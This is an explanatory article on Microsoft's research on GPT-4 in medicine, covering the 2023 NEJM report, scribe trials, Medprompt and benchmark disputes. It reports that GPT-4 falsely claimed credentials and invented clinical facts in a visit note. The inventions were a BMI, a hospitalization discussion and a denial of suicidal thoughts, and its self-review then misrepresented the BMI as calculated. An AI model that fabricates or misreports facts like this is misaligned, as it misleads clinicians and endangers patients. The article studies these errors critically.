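# Microsoft Research on GPT-4 in Medicine: the 2023 NEJM Article, Medprompt and the Dispute over Exam Scores

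## The New England Journal article of March 2023

GPT-4 is a language model, a program that writes text in response to text, which OpenAI released to the public in March 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had the model months earlier, and some of its researchers spent that time trying it on medicine. Microsoft researchers published two influential papers on the subject that year. One appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) on 30 March and presented GPT-4 as a possible aid with visit notes, medical questions and consultations between doctors. The other, from November, described Medprompt, a way of preparing the input to GPT-4. With Medprompt, the unmodified model scored higher on multiple-choice tests than a competitor trained specially for medicine. Researchers have argued ever since about how well exam scores indicate a model's usefulness in the clinic.

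### Terms and companies

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, using an algorithm that adjusts billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until the predictions are good. GPT-4 is a general model because OpenAI trained it on broad data for many tasks. A specialist model, such as Google's Med-PaLM 2 in medicine, has had further training on data from one field. This fine-tuning changes its parameters.

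A prompt is the text a user gives the model, from a one-line question to the full transcript of a conversation. It influences the answer without changing the model itself. A few-shot prompt includes a few solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Medical benchmarks draw heavily on the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE), the three-step exam that doctors must pass to practise in the US. The best known, MedQA, is a public collection of USMLE-style questions, with 1,273 in its US test set. Public questions carry a risk of contamination, which means that they were in a model's training data and its score may therefore be higher than its ability warrants.

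Microsoft had invested in OpenAI since 2019, and in 2022 it bought Nuance Communications, a maker of speech software for doctors. Nuance's products included Dragon Ambient eXperience (DAX), which records a clinician's conversation with a patient and turns it into a note for the medical record. Peter Lee and Sébastien Bubeck of Microsoft Research wrote the NEJM article with Joseph Petro of Nuance.

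### The three demonstrations

*Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine* (Lee, Bubeck and Petro, 2023) is a special report built on examples, with no trial or table of results. Microsoft Research and OpenAI had been studying medical uses of GPT-4 for six months by then. The authors ran the printed examples on a prerelease version in December 2022, then reran them on the public version of March 2023. They found that the newer answers were better and no longer contained the hallucinations in the printed examples. They also warned that the model was changing almost constantly and that its behavior could get worse as well as better.

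The article appeared alongside the opening of an NEJM series on AI in medicine. One of the two guest editors, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, had also used GPT-4 for months before its release and wrote *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023) with Lee. The article therefore came from a small group of people with early access, at a time when few outsiders could have repeated the work.

In an introductory example, GPT-4 was asked about the diabetes drug metformin and gave a sound summary of its uses and side effects. The user then asked how it had learned so much, and GPT-4 answered that it had a master's degree in public health and a family history of diabetes. Lee and colleagues pasted the conversation into a new session and asked GPT-4 to find errors, and it correctly objected that a chatbot has no education or personal experience. They concluded that users must verify GPT-4's output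 and that GPT-4 can help them do it.

The first of the three medical demonstrations is a visit note, discussed below. The USMLE example concerns a 12-year-old girl with swollen legs and blood in her urine a week after a sore throat. GPT-4 correctly chose a low level of the immune protein C3 from five possible laboratory findings and explained the diagnosis, a kidney inflammation that can follow a streptococcal infection. Lee and colleagues add that GPT-4 answers more than 90 percent of USMLE questions correctly. The article does not give the number of questions or the scoring method, but other Microsoft researchers published measured scores the same month.

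The last example is a "curbside consult", an informal question from one doctor to another. A clinician asks what would point to a flare-up in a patient who is short of breath and has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. GPT-4 listed six signs and cautioned that heart failure or a clot in the lung can look similar. When the clinician added that the patient had no phlegm but was tired and had bluish skin, GPT-4 replied that this could be a severe flare-up needing urgent care, and that the lack of phlegm did not rule one out. From such exchanges the authors concluded that GPT-4 "generally provides useful responses". No panel of doctors graded the answers, and the article does not count how many were useful.

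They wrote that GPT-4 could also add billing codes to a note, draft laboratory orders, write a summary for the patient to take home, condense research papers and explain insurance notices in plain language. They warned that its hallucinations in medicine "can be subtle" and come in convincing prose, and that it was sensitive to the exact wording of a prompt.

The article left open how to evaluate a tool of general ability, how far a user can trust it, and how much fact-checking it needs beyond ordinary proofreading. Later research has worked most on this problem. Earlier medical AI did a single job, such as reading one type of scan, so a developer could define in advance what it should handle and test it on that. GPT-4 is not limited to a defined task in this way. The authors wrote that they "admit our bias as employees of the entities that created GPT-4". Petro's interest was quite direct,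 since the note-taking example showed the task that his company's product performs.

### The note about Meg

The visit note deserves the most attention because readers can check it fully. The article prints the transcript, GPT-4's first note, GPT-4's review of that note and the revision. The conversation comes from a public dataset. Meg, a 20-year-old student and competitive runner, sees a clinician because her nutritionist and her mother worry about how little she eats. The clinician takes her blood pressure and pulse, reads out her height of 5 ft 5 in, and mentions an irregular heart rhythm and downy hair on her back and arms. The clinician also weighs Meg with her back to the scale, and nobody says the weight aloud.

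GPT-4's first note reads like the work of a competent doctor, but it gives Meg an invented body-mass index (BMI) of 14.8. BMI is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in meters, and GPT-4 was not given her weight.

The authors then opened a separate session, supplied the transcript and the note, and asked for any facts in the note that the transcript did not explicitly contain. GPT-4 listed the BMI first. But it described the figure as "calculated from her weight and height" and not mentioned by the clinician, and suggested adding that it was based on the clinician's measurement, although it had no evidence of such a measurement. GPT-4 also wrote that the clinician had not specified the blood tests, but in the transcript the clinician asks to check Meg's "electrolytes and your blood count".

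The clinician then supplied the missing weight, 87 lb, named the blood test and asked for a revised note. GPT-4 now had enough information to calculate Meg's BMI, which is about 14.5 at 87 lb (39.5 kg) and 5 ft 5 in (1.651 m). The revised note gives the weight and height, "resulting in a BMI of 14.8", but at her height that would require a weight of about 89 lb. GPT-4 had kept the BMI it invented earlier and presented it as the result of the real measurements.

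The BMI is the error that the authors discuss. A line-by-line comparison of the revised note with the transcript turns up others.

| Statement in the revised note | What the clinician and Meg said | Effect of the check |
|---|---|---|
| BMI of 14.8 | 5 ft 5 in and, later, 87 lb: about 14.5 | Flagged, then kept |
| The clinician discussed hospitalization or intensive outpatient treatment with Meg and her mother | Nothing about either; the transcript ends as the clinician proposes to bring the mother in | Missed |
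| Meg "denies feeling suicidal" | The clinician asks; Meg replies that she is busy and "not concerned about happiness" | Missed |
| A history of depression | The clinician recalls that Meg was "quite unhappy" last time | Missed |
| A blood count "to assess her anemia and possible bone marrow suppression" | The clinician orders the test and gives no reason; nobody mentions anemia | New in the revision |

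The difference between 14.5 and 14.8 hardly matters for treatment, since Meg is dangerously thin either way. The talk about hospitalization and the denial of suicidal thoughts are more serious errors, because neither occurred in the conversation that GPT-4 received. A colleague who opened this record the following week would believe that somebody had warned the family about admission and that Meg had answered the question about suicide. Lee and colleagues wrote in the caption that GPT-4 "identified several errors and corrected the note", but did not mention the errors that remained.

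One example can't establish an error rate, and the public version no longer produced the invented BMI on the first attempt. The second pass was also partly useful, because it directed a human reader to the right number, though the reader still had to do the arithmetic. But the example gives little support for letting a model review its own note instead of comparing the note with the conversation. A model that has filled a gap with a plausible detail may judge that detail plausible again when it rereads the note, and asking it to rewrite the text gives it another chance to add things, which is how the anemia got in.

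### Stanford's test with clinicians' own questions

On 31 March 2023, a day after the article's publication date, Stanford HAI's *How Well Do Large Language Models Support Clinician Information Needs?* (2023) objected that the NEJM examples, though they looked promising, offered no quantitative evaluation, and gave early results from such an evaluation. NEJM printed two letters about the article on 22 June, one from Kataoka and So (2023) in Japan and one from Fernandes and Souto (2023) in Brazil.

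The full paper followed in April. Dash, Thapa and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4*, took their questions from a consultation service at Stanford. Between 2017 and 2019, clinicians had sent the service questions that the medical literature did not answer well, and specialists had answered them by analyzing the records of similar patients. One clinician asked whether peak blood glucose differs between adults who take ibuprofen and adults who take acetaminophen. From 154 such requests, the researchers kept 66 that made sense outside Stanford and had a written report to compare against. They gave each question to GPT-4 and its predecessor GPT-3.5 with a one- or two-sentence instruction and kept the first response. Two of the researchers, Eric Horvitz and Matthew Lungren, worked at Microsoft.

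Twelve physicians then judged whether each response contained an error serious enough that it could harm a patient, and whether it resembled the specialists' report and would lead them to the same action. At least seven of the twelve had to agree for a verdict.

| Majority verdict on 66 questions | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the specialists' report | 8 | 13 |
| Disagrees | 20 | 15 |
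| Unable to assess | 9 | 3 |
| No majority | 29 | 35 |
| Potentially harmful | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4 matched the specialists on about one question in five. It did better than GPT-3.5 except on made-up references, which appeared in nine of its responses and two of the older model's. The clean record on harm is less reassuring because at least one of the twelve physicians saw possible harm in 22 responses, and the physicians agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would produce. Their Fleiss's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was 0.09 on harm and 0.14 on whether responses matched the report.

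Stanford HAI had given a much higher figure in March, 41 percent agreement for GPT-4. The two figures are compatible because the March one counts individual physicians' ratings, on 64 questions, while the later one counts questions on which most physicians agreed. If five of twelve physicians approve of an answer, their votes raise the first figure but not the second. STAT News wrote that almost 60 percent of answers disagreed with the specialists or were not clearly relevant, but about half of the ratings in that group were "unable to assess". Where most physicians chose that option, Dash and colleagues found that the specialists' own report had not settled the question, often because too few patients fitted it.

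The specialists' reports were also a hard standard to match, because they drew on one hospital's records, which GPT-4 had never seen. A small local sample can be wrong where the literature is right. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that an answer that differs from the report may still be useful and that a matching one may be falsely reassuring. Their test does show that on questions clinicians had actually asked, not selected to show the model at its best, GPT-4 with a plain prompt usually failed to give an answer that most of the panel would have recognized as the specialists'. That result falls some way short of the claim that GPT-4 "generally provides useful responses".

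The Stanford group also sent GPT-4 the same question several times over several days. The answers shared little wording, with an average Jaccard similarity (the share of words that two texts have in common) of 0.29 between pairs. In the ibuprofen case, the answers differed in substance as well as wording. According to one, there was no significant difference between the drugs, while another described limited evidence of small effects from each. The NEJM article used single transcripts as evidence, which cannot show this variation.

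### Trials of AI note-taking

Of the three uses in the NEJM article, hospitals adopted note-taking fastest, and by 2025 there were randomized trials of it. These trials test commercial products, usually called ambient AI scribes, rather than GPT-4 alone. Microsoft's DAX Copilot is typical. According to *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, the clinician records the visit on a phone, and within minutes a draft note appears in the patient's record for the clinician to review.

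Paul Lukac and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) ran the trial most relevant to Microsoft's product, DAX Copilot. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), they randomly assigned 238 physicians to use DAX Copilot, use a competing scribe called Nabla or work as usual for two months from November 2024. Compared with usual care, Nabla cut the time spent writing each note by 9.5 percent. The trial found no clear effect for DAX, which cut the time by 1.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a 9.4 percent reduction to a 5.9 percent increase. Even the gain with Nabla was small. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians using Nabla spent 41 seconds less on each note, while the control group spent 18 seconds less without a scribe.

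Microsoft had advertised much larger time savings. According to Healthcare IT News' *Ambient AI doesn't improve efficiency across the board, study finds*, the company reported that clinicians at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago spent 24 percent less time drafting notes with DAX. Part of the gap may come from how often clinicians used it, which was in at least half of patient encounters at Northwestern but only a third of visits in the UCLA trial. *The STREAMLINE Pilot Study on Time Reduction and Efficiency in AI-Mediated Logging* (2025), a smaller randomized trial of DAX, weakly supports this explanation. The seven clinicians who used DAX most saved 1.4 minutes per problem-focused visit, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the researchers formed that group only after the trial.

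Heavier use did go with a clearer time saving at the University of Wisconsin. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, Afshar and Baumann (2026) introduced the scribe Abridge to 66 practitioners in three randomly assigned waves. Median use was 71 percent, and time in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. An apparent drop in after-hours work was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed outliers. A much larger study without random assignment found a similar saving. According to The Medical Republic's *Not much time saved by AI scribes, large study finds*, the 1,809 clinicians who took up DAX Copilot, Abridge or Ambience saved 16 minutes of documentation per eight-hour day relative to colleagues who did not.

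Clinicians seem to like the tools more than the time saved would explain. In the UCLA trial, physicians using either scribe had better scores on burnout and workload, though Lukac and colleagues treat those as secondary findings that need confirmation. Physicians also knew whether they had a scribe, which could have influenced their scores.

There is much less evidence on errors than on time. The UCLA physicians reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", an average of 2.7 on a five-point scale for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla. The most common were omissions and wrong pronouns, and there was one mild safety event. This is probably an undercount, because it includes only errors that busy readers noticed and remembered. At Wisconsin, Afshar and Baumann had a language model grade nearly 8,000 notes, and it gave them 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy. The sample is large, but the method relies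 on one model to catch what another has made up, and Meg's note is a reason for caution about that. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a review from August 2026, concluded that existing studies are not enough to verify the accuracy of the notes, or their net benefit after accounting for the time spent checking them.

Newer products can still make the kind of mistake that GPT-4 made in 2022. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one staged visit, the clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint for a sore wrist, then chose a wrist brace instead. The scribe's note recorded the thumb splint as applied.

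## GPT-4's exam scores and the Medprompt method, March to November 2023

The claim about exam questions was the easiest part of the NEJM article to test, because USMLE practice questions come with an answer key. Ten days before the article's date, another Microsoft group had reported GPT-4's scores on official practice material and several public benchmarks in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (Nori, King and colleagues, 2023). Four of the paper's five authors worked at Microsoft and the fifth at OpenAI.

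### Official practice questions and a plain prompt

The researchers bought 2,173 self-assessment questions from the National Board of Medical Examiners, which helps run the exam, and took 376 more from the sample papers on the USMLE website. They kept the prompt plain. It had one line introducing multiple-choice questions about medical knowledge, then the question, its lettered options, and the word "Answer" with an open bracket, so that GPT-4 would give a letter next without reasoning in writing first. The few-shot version began with five other questions, drawn at random from the same set, and their answers.

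| Practice material | GPT-4, five examples | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-3.5, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment (2,173 questions) | 86.65% | 83.76% | 53.61% |
| Sample exam (376 questions) | 86.70% | 84.31% | 58.78% |

A human candidate needs roughly 60 percent to pass. The study's introduction describes GPT-4's two higher scores as zero-shot, but the results tables show that they are the scores with five examples.

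None of these figures matches the "more than 90%" in the NEJM article, or the words "almost all" in one of its captions. Lee and colleagues supported the claim with a 2021 book chapter that is about the exam and predates GPT-4. GPT-4 scored above 90 percent on only one part of one set, Step 3 of the sample exam. Leaving out questions that refer to an image, which this version of GPT-4 could not see, raises the totals to 89.5 and 87.8 percent. Nori and colleagues also tested GPT-4-base, the model before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions and avoid unsafe answers. It did better than the public version, but its scores on the three steps of the self-assessment still average about 88 percent. Perhaps Lee and colleagues used a different version or an easier selection of questions. A score of 87 percent is still far above the pass mark, but it means about 13 wrong answers in every hundred,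 where the article implied fewer than ten.

The March study also examined calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The researchers measured confidence by the probability GPT-4 assigned to the answer letter it chose. Where that probability averaged 0.96, GPT-4 was right 93 percent of the time. At a similar level of confidence, GPT-3.5 was right only 55 percent of the time. Good calibration would be valuable in a clinic, because a doctor could check the doubtful answers first. But the method needs a fixed list of options, and Nori and colleagues had no equivalent for long free text, such as the note about Meg, where a reader would most need a warning.

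They also briefly tried two ways to improve the prompt. Asking GPT-4 for a chain of thought, meaning reasoning steps written out before the final answer, brought no benefit. Replacing the random examples with ones that clinicians had picked for Google's models raised the MedQA score from 81.4 to 82.3 percent but slightly lowered the scores on three other tests. At that point there was little sign that better prompts would help much.

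### Med-PaLM 2, the specialist to beat

Google instead trained a model for medicine. In *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Singhal, Tu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Google's general model PaLM 2 on medical questions with known answers, including 10,178 from MedQA's training set and 182,822 from MedMCQA, a collection of Indian entrance-exam questions. They added 64 examples of longer answers to the kinds of questions patients ask.

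For multiple-choice tests, they also devised a prompting method called ensemble refinement, which runs the model 44 times per question. Med-PaLM 2 first answers the question 11 times, explaining its reasoning each time. It then reads those 11 attempts and writes an improved answer, and does this second step 33 times. The most common of the 33 answers is the final answer.

With this method, the main Med-PaLM 2 model scored 85.4 percent on MedQA. The better-known figure of 86.5 percent came from a variant that Google fine-tuned on MedQA alone, without the training on longer answers. GPT-4-base, a general model with no medical fine-tuning, had almost matched this variant before Medprompt existed. It scored 86.1 percent with five random examples, a difference of about five questions out of 1,273. The public could not use GPT-4-base, however, and the public version of GPT-4 scored 81.4 percent.

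Exam scores were also only part of Google's case for Med-PaLM 2. Singhal and colleagues had physicians compare the model's answers to 1,066 consumer health questions with answers that other physicians had written. The panel preferred the model's answers on eight of nine criteria, but the physicians' answers did better at avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant content. Length may have helped the model, since its median answer on a smaller set was 794 characters long, compared with 337.5 for the physicians. Microsoft's later comparison covers only the multiple-choice tests, so it doesn't show which model would have written better replies to patients.

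### How Medprompt works

In November 2023, Nori, Yin Tat Lee (not the Peter Lee of the NEJM article) and colleagues returned to prompting with a larger team in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* Their method, Medprompt, is a short program that prepares a stock of worked examples, chooses the most relevant ones for each question and then runs GPT-4 several times.

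The preparation happens once for each benchmark:

1. A second model, OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, converts every question in the benchmark's training set into an embedding. This is a long list of numbers, or vector, and questions with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. GPT-4 writes a chain of thought for each training question and chooses an answer.
3. The program checks that answer against the key. If it is right, the program stores the question with its vector, reasoning and answer. If it is wrong, the program discards the question.

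The program then handles each test question as follows:

4. It computes the question's vector and finds the five stored questions nearest to it.
5. It writes a prompt containing those five questions with their reasoning and answers, followed by the test question with its options in shuffled order. GPT-4 reasons in writing and picks an option. The program does this five times, with a new shuffle each time.
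6. The answer that GPT-4 chose most often becomes the final answer.

"Nearest" in step 4 means the smallest cosine distance. For two vectors a and b,

distance(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Dividing by the lengths makes the distance depend only on direction. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For example, the two-entry vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a dot product of 24 and each have length 5, so the distance between them is 1 − 24/25, or 0.04.

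In an invented test question, a man who started the blood-pressure drug lisinopril three weeks ago has swollen lips and tongue, but no hives or itching. The test-taker must choose the cause of the swelling from (A) release of histamine, (B) a build-up of bradykinin, (C) low blood protein or (D) a blocked lymph vessel. The right answer is B, because lisinopril blocks an enzyme that breaks down bradykinin, a substance that makes small blood vessels leak.

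Suppose the training set has a question about a dry cough in a woman taking enalapril, a drug of the same class as lisinopril. During preparation, GPT-4 traced the cough to bradykinin and chose correctly, so the program kept the question and the reasoning. It discarded a question about hives after a bee sting because GPT-4 got that one wrong. When the program receives the lisinopril question, the enalapril question is among its five nearest neighbors. GPT-4 reads the worked examples and answers five times. Bradykinin is option B in the first run, D in the second and A in the third, so the program has to count votes by answer rather than by letter. GPT-4 chooses bradykinin four times and histamine once, and the program returns bradykinin.

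Medprompt shuffles the answer options because language models tend to favor certain positions in a list, regardless of the options' content. GPT-4 does this too, though less than other models. If it favored the first option, using five different orders would spread that error over several answers, and the vote would probably remove it.

### The score on MedQA

Medprompt scored 90.2 percent on MedQA, against 86.5 for the Med-PaLM 2 variant. That is about 47 more correct answers out of 1,273, too many to attribute to chance. The advertised 27 percent cut in errors is the drop in error rate from 13.5 to 9.8 percent. Microsoft and Google both used the version of MedQA with four options per question. The original has five, and in March the extra wrong option had lowered GPT-4's score by almost three points.

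Medprompt also takes five runs per question, compared with 44 for ensemble refinement. These figures leave out Medprompt's preparation, which adds eight runs per test question if the program works through all 10,178 MedQA training questions. The preparation is done only once, however, and Google also had to fine-tune its model.

The researchers added one component at a time to see where the gain came from. Microsoft's announcement, *The Power of Prompting*, gives the score at each stage.

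| Prompt | MedQA score | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 81.7% | |
| Random examples added | 83.9% | 2.2 |
| GPT-4's reasoning added to the examples | 87.3% | 3.4 |
| Nearest examples in place of random ones | 88.4% | 1.1 |
| Five shuffled runs and a vote | 90.2% | 1.8 |

The written reasoning contributed most. Nori and colleagues credit the vote with 2.2 points, but these stages give 1.8. The higher number fits a larger version of Medprompt, which used 20 examples and 11 runs and reached 90.6 percent. The researchers caution that the gains depend on the order in which they added the parts, so the table shows only roughly how much each one contributes.

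In a separate test, Nori and colleagues compared GPT-4's own reasoning with the reasoning that experts had written for Med-PaLM 2, using five fixed examples and a single run. GPT-4 scored 86.9 percent with its own reasoning and 83.8 percent with the experts'. The experts' reasoning was no better than random examples with no reasoning, which fits the disappointing trials in March. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's longer, more detailed explanations suit the model better, or that the experts made assumptions that did not hold for every question.

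The explanations that worked better were not necessarily more accurate. Step 3 checks only the final answer, so a wrong explanation passes if it ends on the right letter. The Medprompt paper acknowledges this, and the sample explanation it prints seems to be an example. The question is which muscle would help a runner whose fourth and fifth ribs do not rise properly. GPT-4 correctly chooses the pectoralis minor, a small chest muscle, but explains that it can "depress the ribs during exhalation". In standard anatomy, that muscle raises the ribs when the shoulder blade is fixed, which is why it helps here. The experts' explanation is shorter and avoids the mistake. One example can't show how common such errors are among the stored explanations, but GPT-4 can evidently score well on the exam with some bad reasoning in the prompt.

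To avoid tuning the method to the test, the researchers set aside a random 20 percent of each benchmark before they began and did not look at it until the end. Medprompt averaged 91.3 percent on those questions and 90.6 percent on the rest. This is good evidence that they had not fitted the prompt to particular questions, but it can't rule out contamination, because OpenAI could have trained GPT-4 on questions from either part.

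### Nine benchmarks, one tie and one question

Microsoft also announced the top reported results on all nine multiple-choice benchmarks in MultiMedQA, a collection that Google had assembled. Six of the nine are short subject tests from MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. Another, PubMedQA, consists of research questions to be answered yes, no or maybe from a paper's abstract. The leads differ in size, which is clearer in numbers of questions than in percentages.

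| Benchmark | Questions | Med-PaLM 2, best result | GPT-4 with Medprompt | Lead in questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 1,273 | 86.5% | 90.2% | 47 |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 72.3% | 79.1% | about 284 |
| PubMedQA | 500 | 81.8% | 82.0% | 1 |
| Clinical knowledge | 265 | 88.7% | 95.8% | 19 |
| Medical genetics | 100 | 92.0% | 98.0% | 6 |
| Anatomy | 135 | 84.4% | 89.6% | 7 |
| Professional medicine | 272 | 95.2% | 95.2% | 0 |
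| College biology | 144 | 95.8% | 97.9% | 3 |
| College medicine | 173 | 83.2% | 89.0% | 10 |

The claim that Medprompt beat Med-PaLM 2 on every test is too strong. Medprompt tied on professional medicine and led by a single question on PubMedQA. Singhal and colleagues had already warned about PubMedQA because they thought most of the remaining failures came from errors in the answer key. On professional medicine, Med-PaLM 2 scored 95.2 percent with a plain few-shot prompt and no voting, so Medprompt used more runs to reach the same score.

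GPT-4 with Medprompt still clearly beat Med-PaLM 2 overall. Its leads on MedQA and MedMCQA are based on thousands of questions, and the comparison favored Google, because the Med-PaLM 2 column takes the best of several prompting methods for each benchmark, while Microsoft used one method throughout.

### The answer key and the newer model

Nori and colleagues wrote that automatic reasoning "removes dependency on special human expertise and medical datasets". It does remove the need for doctors to write explanations, but steps 1 to 3 still need a large set of questions like those on the test, with correct answers, all written by people. For MedQA, the natural source is the training set Google used to fine-tune Med-PaLM 2. Google used the questions to change the model's parameters, while Microsoft put a few of them at a time into the prompt. The comparison was therefore more between two ways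 of using labeled exam questions than between a specialist model and one with no help from medicine.

Microsoft could reply that its method depends little on the training set. Choosing the nearest examples rather than random ones added just 1.1 points, so a handful of solved questions would probably have kept most of the gain. The company's main practical argument was that fine-tuning takes computing power and skills that many smaller organizations lack. The need for an answer key matters more outside exams. Clinicians wrote to Stanford's consultation service because the literature had no good answer to their questions, so nobody could have supplied a set of similar questions with reliable answers.

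The baseline is also a problem. The Medprompt paper reports a gain on MedQA from 81.4 to 90.2 percent. The lower figure is the March result from the first public GPT-4, but Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) wrote in *From Medprompt to o1* that the original Medprompt used GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version from November 2023. They also listed the 81.4 percent in a column headed GPT-4 Turbo, though a footnote attributes it to the initial release.

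The stages in Microsoft's announcement allow a rough correction. With random examples and no other help, the model in the Medprompt experiments scored 83.9 percent, while the March model had scored 81.4 with the same kind of prompt. The reasoning, the choice of examples and the vote added another 6.3 points. The 2.5-point difference between the models' scores probably came from the newer model, although small differences in the prompts could account for some of it. This doesn't affect the comparison with Med-PaLM 2, but the paper's central claim is about the power of prompting, which seems to account for about two-thirds of the claimed gain. Changing the model could matter far more than it did here. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0 percent in 2024 without Medprompt.

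### Medprompt outside its home ground

Despite its name, Medprompt has no medical component. Nori and colleagues also tried it on exams in electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law and psychology, and on two sets of nursing license questions. On these exams it beat a zero-shot prompt by an average of 7.3 percentage points, compared with 7.1 on the medical benchmarks. This supports their view that the method is general, and suggests that it mostly makes GPT-4 better at working through multiple-choice questions, whatever the subject.

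All of these tests were multiple choice, and the vote in step 6 relies on that, because free-text answers rarely match word for word and so can't simply be counted. For free-text answers, Nori and colleagues proposed choosing the one whose embedding is closest to the others, or asking GPT-4 to pick among them, but they tested neither method. They also warned that better prompting might make the remaining hallucinations harder to notice.

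A later independent test kept the multiple-choice format but more closely resembled a doctor's work. Chai and Zomorrodi (2025), in *Prompt engineering does not universally improve Large Language Model performance*, took 36 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, and divided each into successive decisions. With Medprompt, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4 Turbo, identified 50.7 percent of the appropriate diagnostic tests, up from 30.8 percent without it. But its score on the differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, fell from 71.1 to 56.0 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 also improved on some decisions and got worse on others.

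The nearest examples did not reliably beat random ones either, but the study was a hard test of that part of the method. Only about 30 percent of the cases served as examples, so the program had around a dozen to choose from, and even the nearest may not have closely resembled the case being tested. Few of the differences in the study were statistically significant. The scoring also counted how many correct options a model selected without penalizing wrong ones, so some of the gain on diagnostic tests may have come from ordering more tests.

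## General and specialist medical models since December 2023

The Medprompt paper argued that good prompting could make a general model outperform one with special medical training. General models have mostly kept their lead on exam questions, but the prompting lost much of its value within a year.

Google reported that its new general model, Gemini Ultra, had scored 90.04 percent on the full MMLU exam, which covers 57 subjects. Microsoft responded in December 2023 with a blog post, *Steering at the Frontier*, which reported that GPT-4 had scored 90.10 percent with an extended version of Medprompt. To improve on the original Medprompt's 89.1 percent, Microsoft ran GPT-4 more times per question and added a simpler prompt, using GPT-4's confidence in its answers to help choose between the results. The lead over Gemini Ultra was about eight questions in 14,000. Outside users could not yet repeat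 the test because OpenAI's public interface did not provide the confidence figures.

Google's next specialist medical model was Med-Gemini, which it fine-tuned on several medical datasets and allowed to search the web. In 2024 it scored 91.1 percent on MedQA, answering about 11 more questions correctly than Medprompt, but a general model soon scored higher than both.

### What o1-preview made unnecessary

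In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and an algorithm makes the rewarded ones more likely. Two months later, Nori and colleagues reported its results on the Medprompt benchmarks. With no special prompting, o1-preview scored 96.0 percent on MedQA, answering about 74 more questions correctly than GPT-4 with Medprompt.

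The improvement was uneven. On MedMCQA, o1-preview scored 83.9 percent against Medprompt's 79.1, but Medprompt scored higher on the clinical knowledge test, 95.8 to 93.6. On the official USMLE self-assessment, o1-preview scored about nine points higher than the first GPT-4 on Steps 1 and 2, but slightly lower on Step 3, with 80.7 percent against 81.3.

The researchers then tried Medprompt's components on o1-preview, running each MedQA test three times because the model's answers vary. Putting five solved examples in the prompt lowered its MedQA score, and on the other benchmarks examples generally made no difference or lowered scores. A fuller description of the task helped slightly. Only voting over several shuffled runs clearly improved scores on every benchmark.

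Medprompt's examples had helped GPT-4 mainly by getting it to reason in writing. OpenAI trained o1-preview to do this without being prompted, so the examples had little to add and, as Nori and colleagues suggest, may have confused it. Voting across several runs removes some of the errors that a single run can make by chance, even when the model reasons well. Prompts could also still affect how long o1-preview reasoned, and its accuracy tended to rise when the researchers told it to take more time. The evidence for this explanation is indirect because OpenAI hid the model's reasoning and o1-preview may differ from GPT-4 in other ways.

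Higher accuracy was expensive. Nori and colleagues calculated what it cost to answer all 1,273 MedQA questions at October 2024 prices.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Whole test | Per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a few examples | about 88% | about $5 | 0.4 cents |
| GPT-4o, Medprompt | about 92% | about $50 | 4 cents |
| o1-preview, five runs and a vote | about 96% | about $500 | 39 cents |

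Each four-point rise means about 51 more correct answers. Going from 88 to 92 percent cost roughly 90 cents per extra correct answer, and going from 92 to 96 cost about $9. Most of the $500 brought very little improvement. A single run of o1-preview would cost about a fifth as much, and it had already scored 96.0 percent in the main comparison. o1-preview was also cheaper and more accurate than the original Medprompt with GPT-4 Turbo. That left Medprompt useful mainly for getting better results from a cheap model.

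### The same model with and without medical training

None of these contests shows whether medical training helps, because the competitors started from different base models, PaLM 2 for Google and GPT-4 for Microsoft. If each name stands for that model's score, then

GPT-4 − Med-PaLM 2 = (GPT-4 − PaLM 2) − (Med-PaLM 2 − PaLM 2)

Microsoft measured the difference between the scores of GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2. The effect of medical training is the difference between the scores of Med-PaLM 2 and PaLM 2, and Microsoft's comparison can't separate that effect from the difference between the two general models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2. Suppose PaLM 2 had scored 75 percent, medical training had raised that to 85, and GPT-4 had scored 90. GPT-4 would have won by five points even though the training had added ten.

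A fairer test compares a medical model with the exact general model its developers started from. *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for seven medical language models and two that also accept images. All were open models, and most had received extra training on medical research papers. Meditron-70B, for example, is a medical version of Meta's Llama 2 70B.

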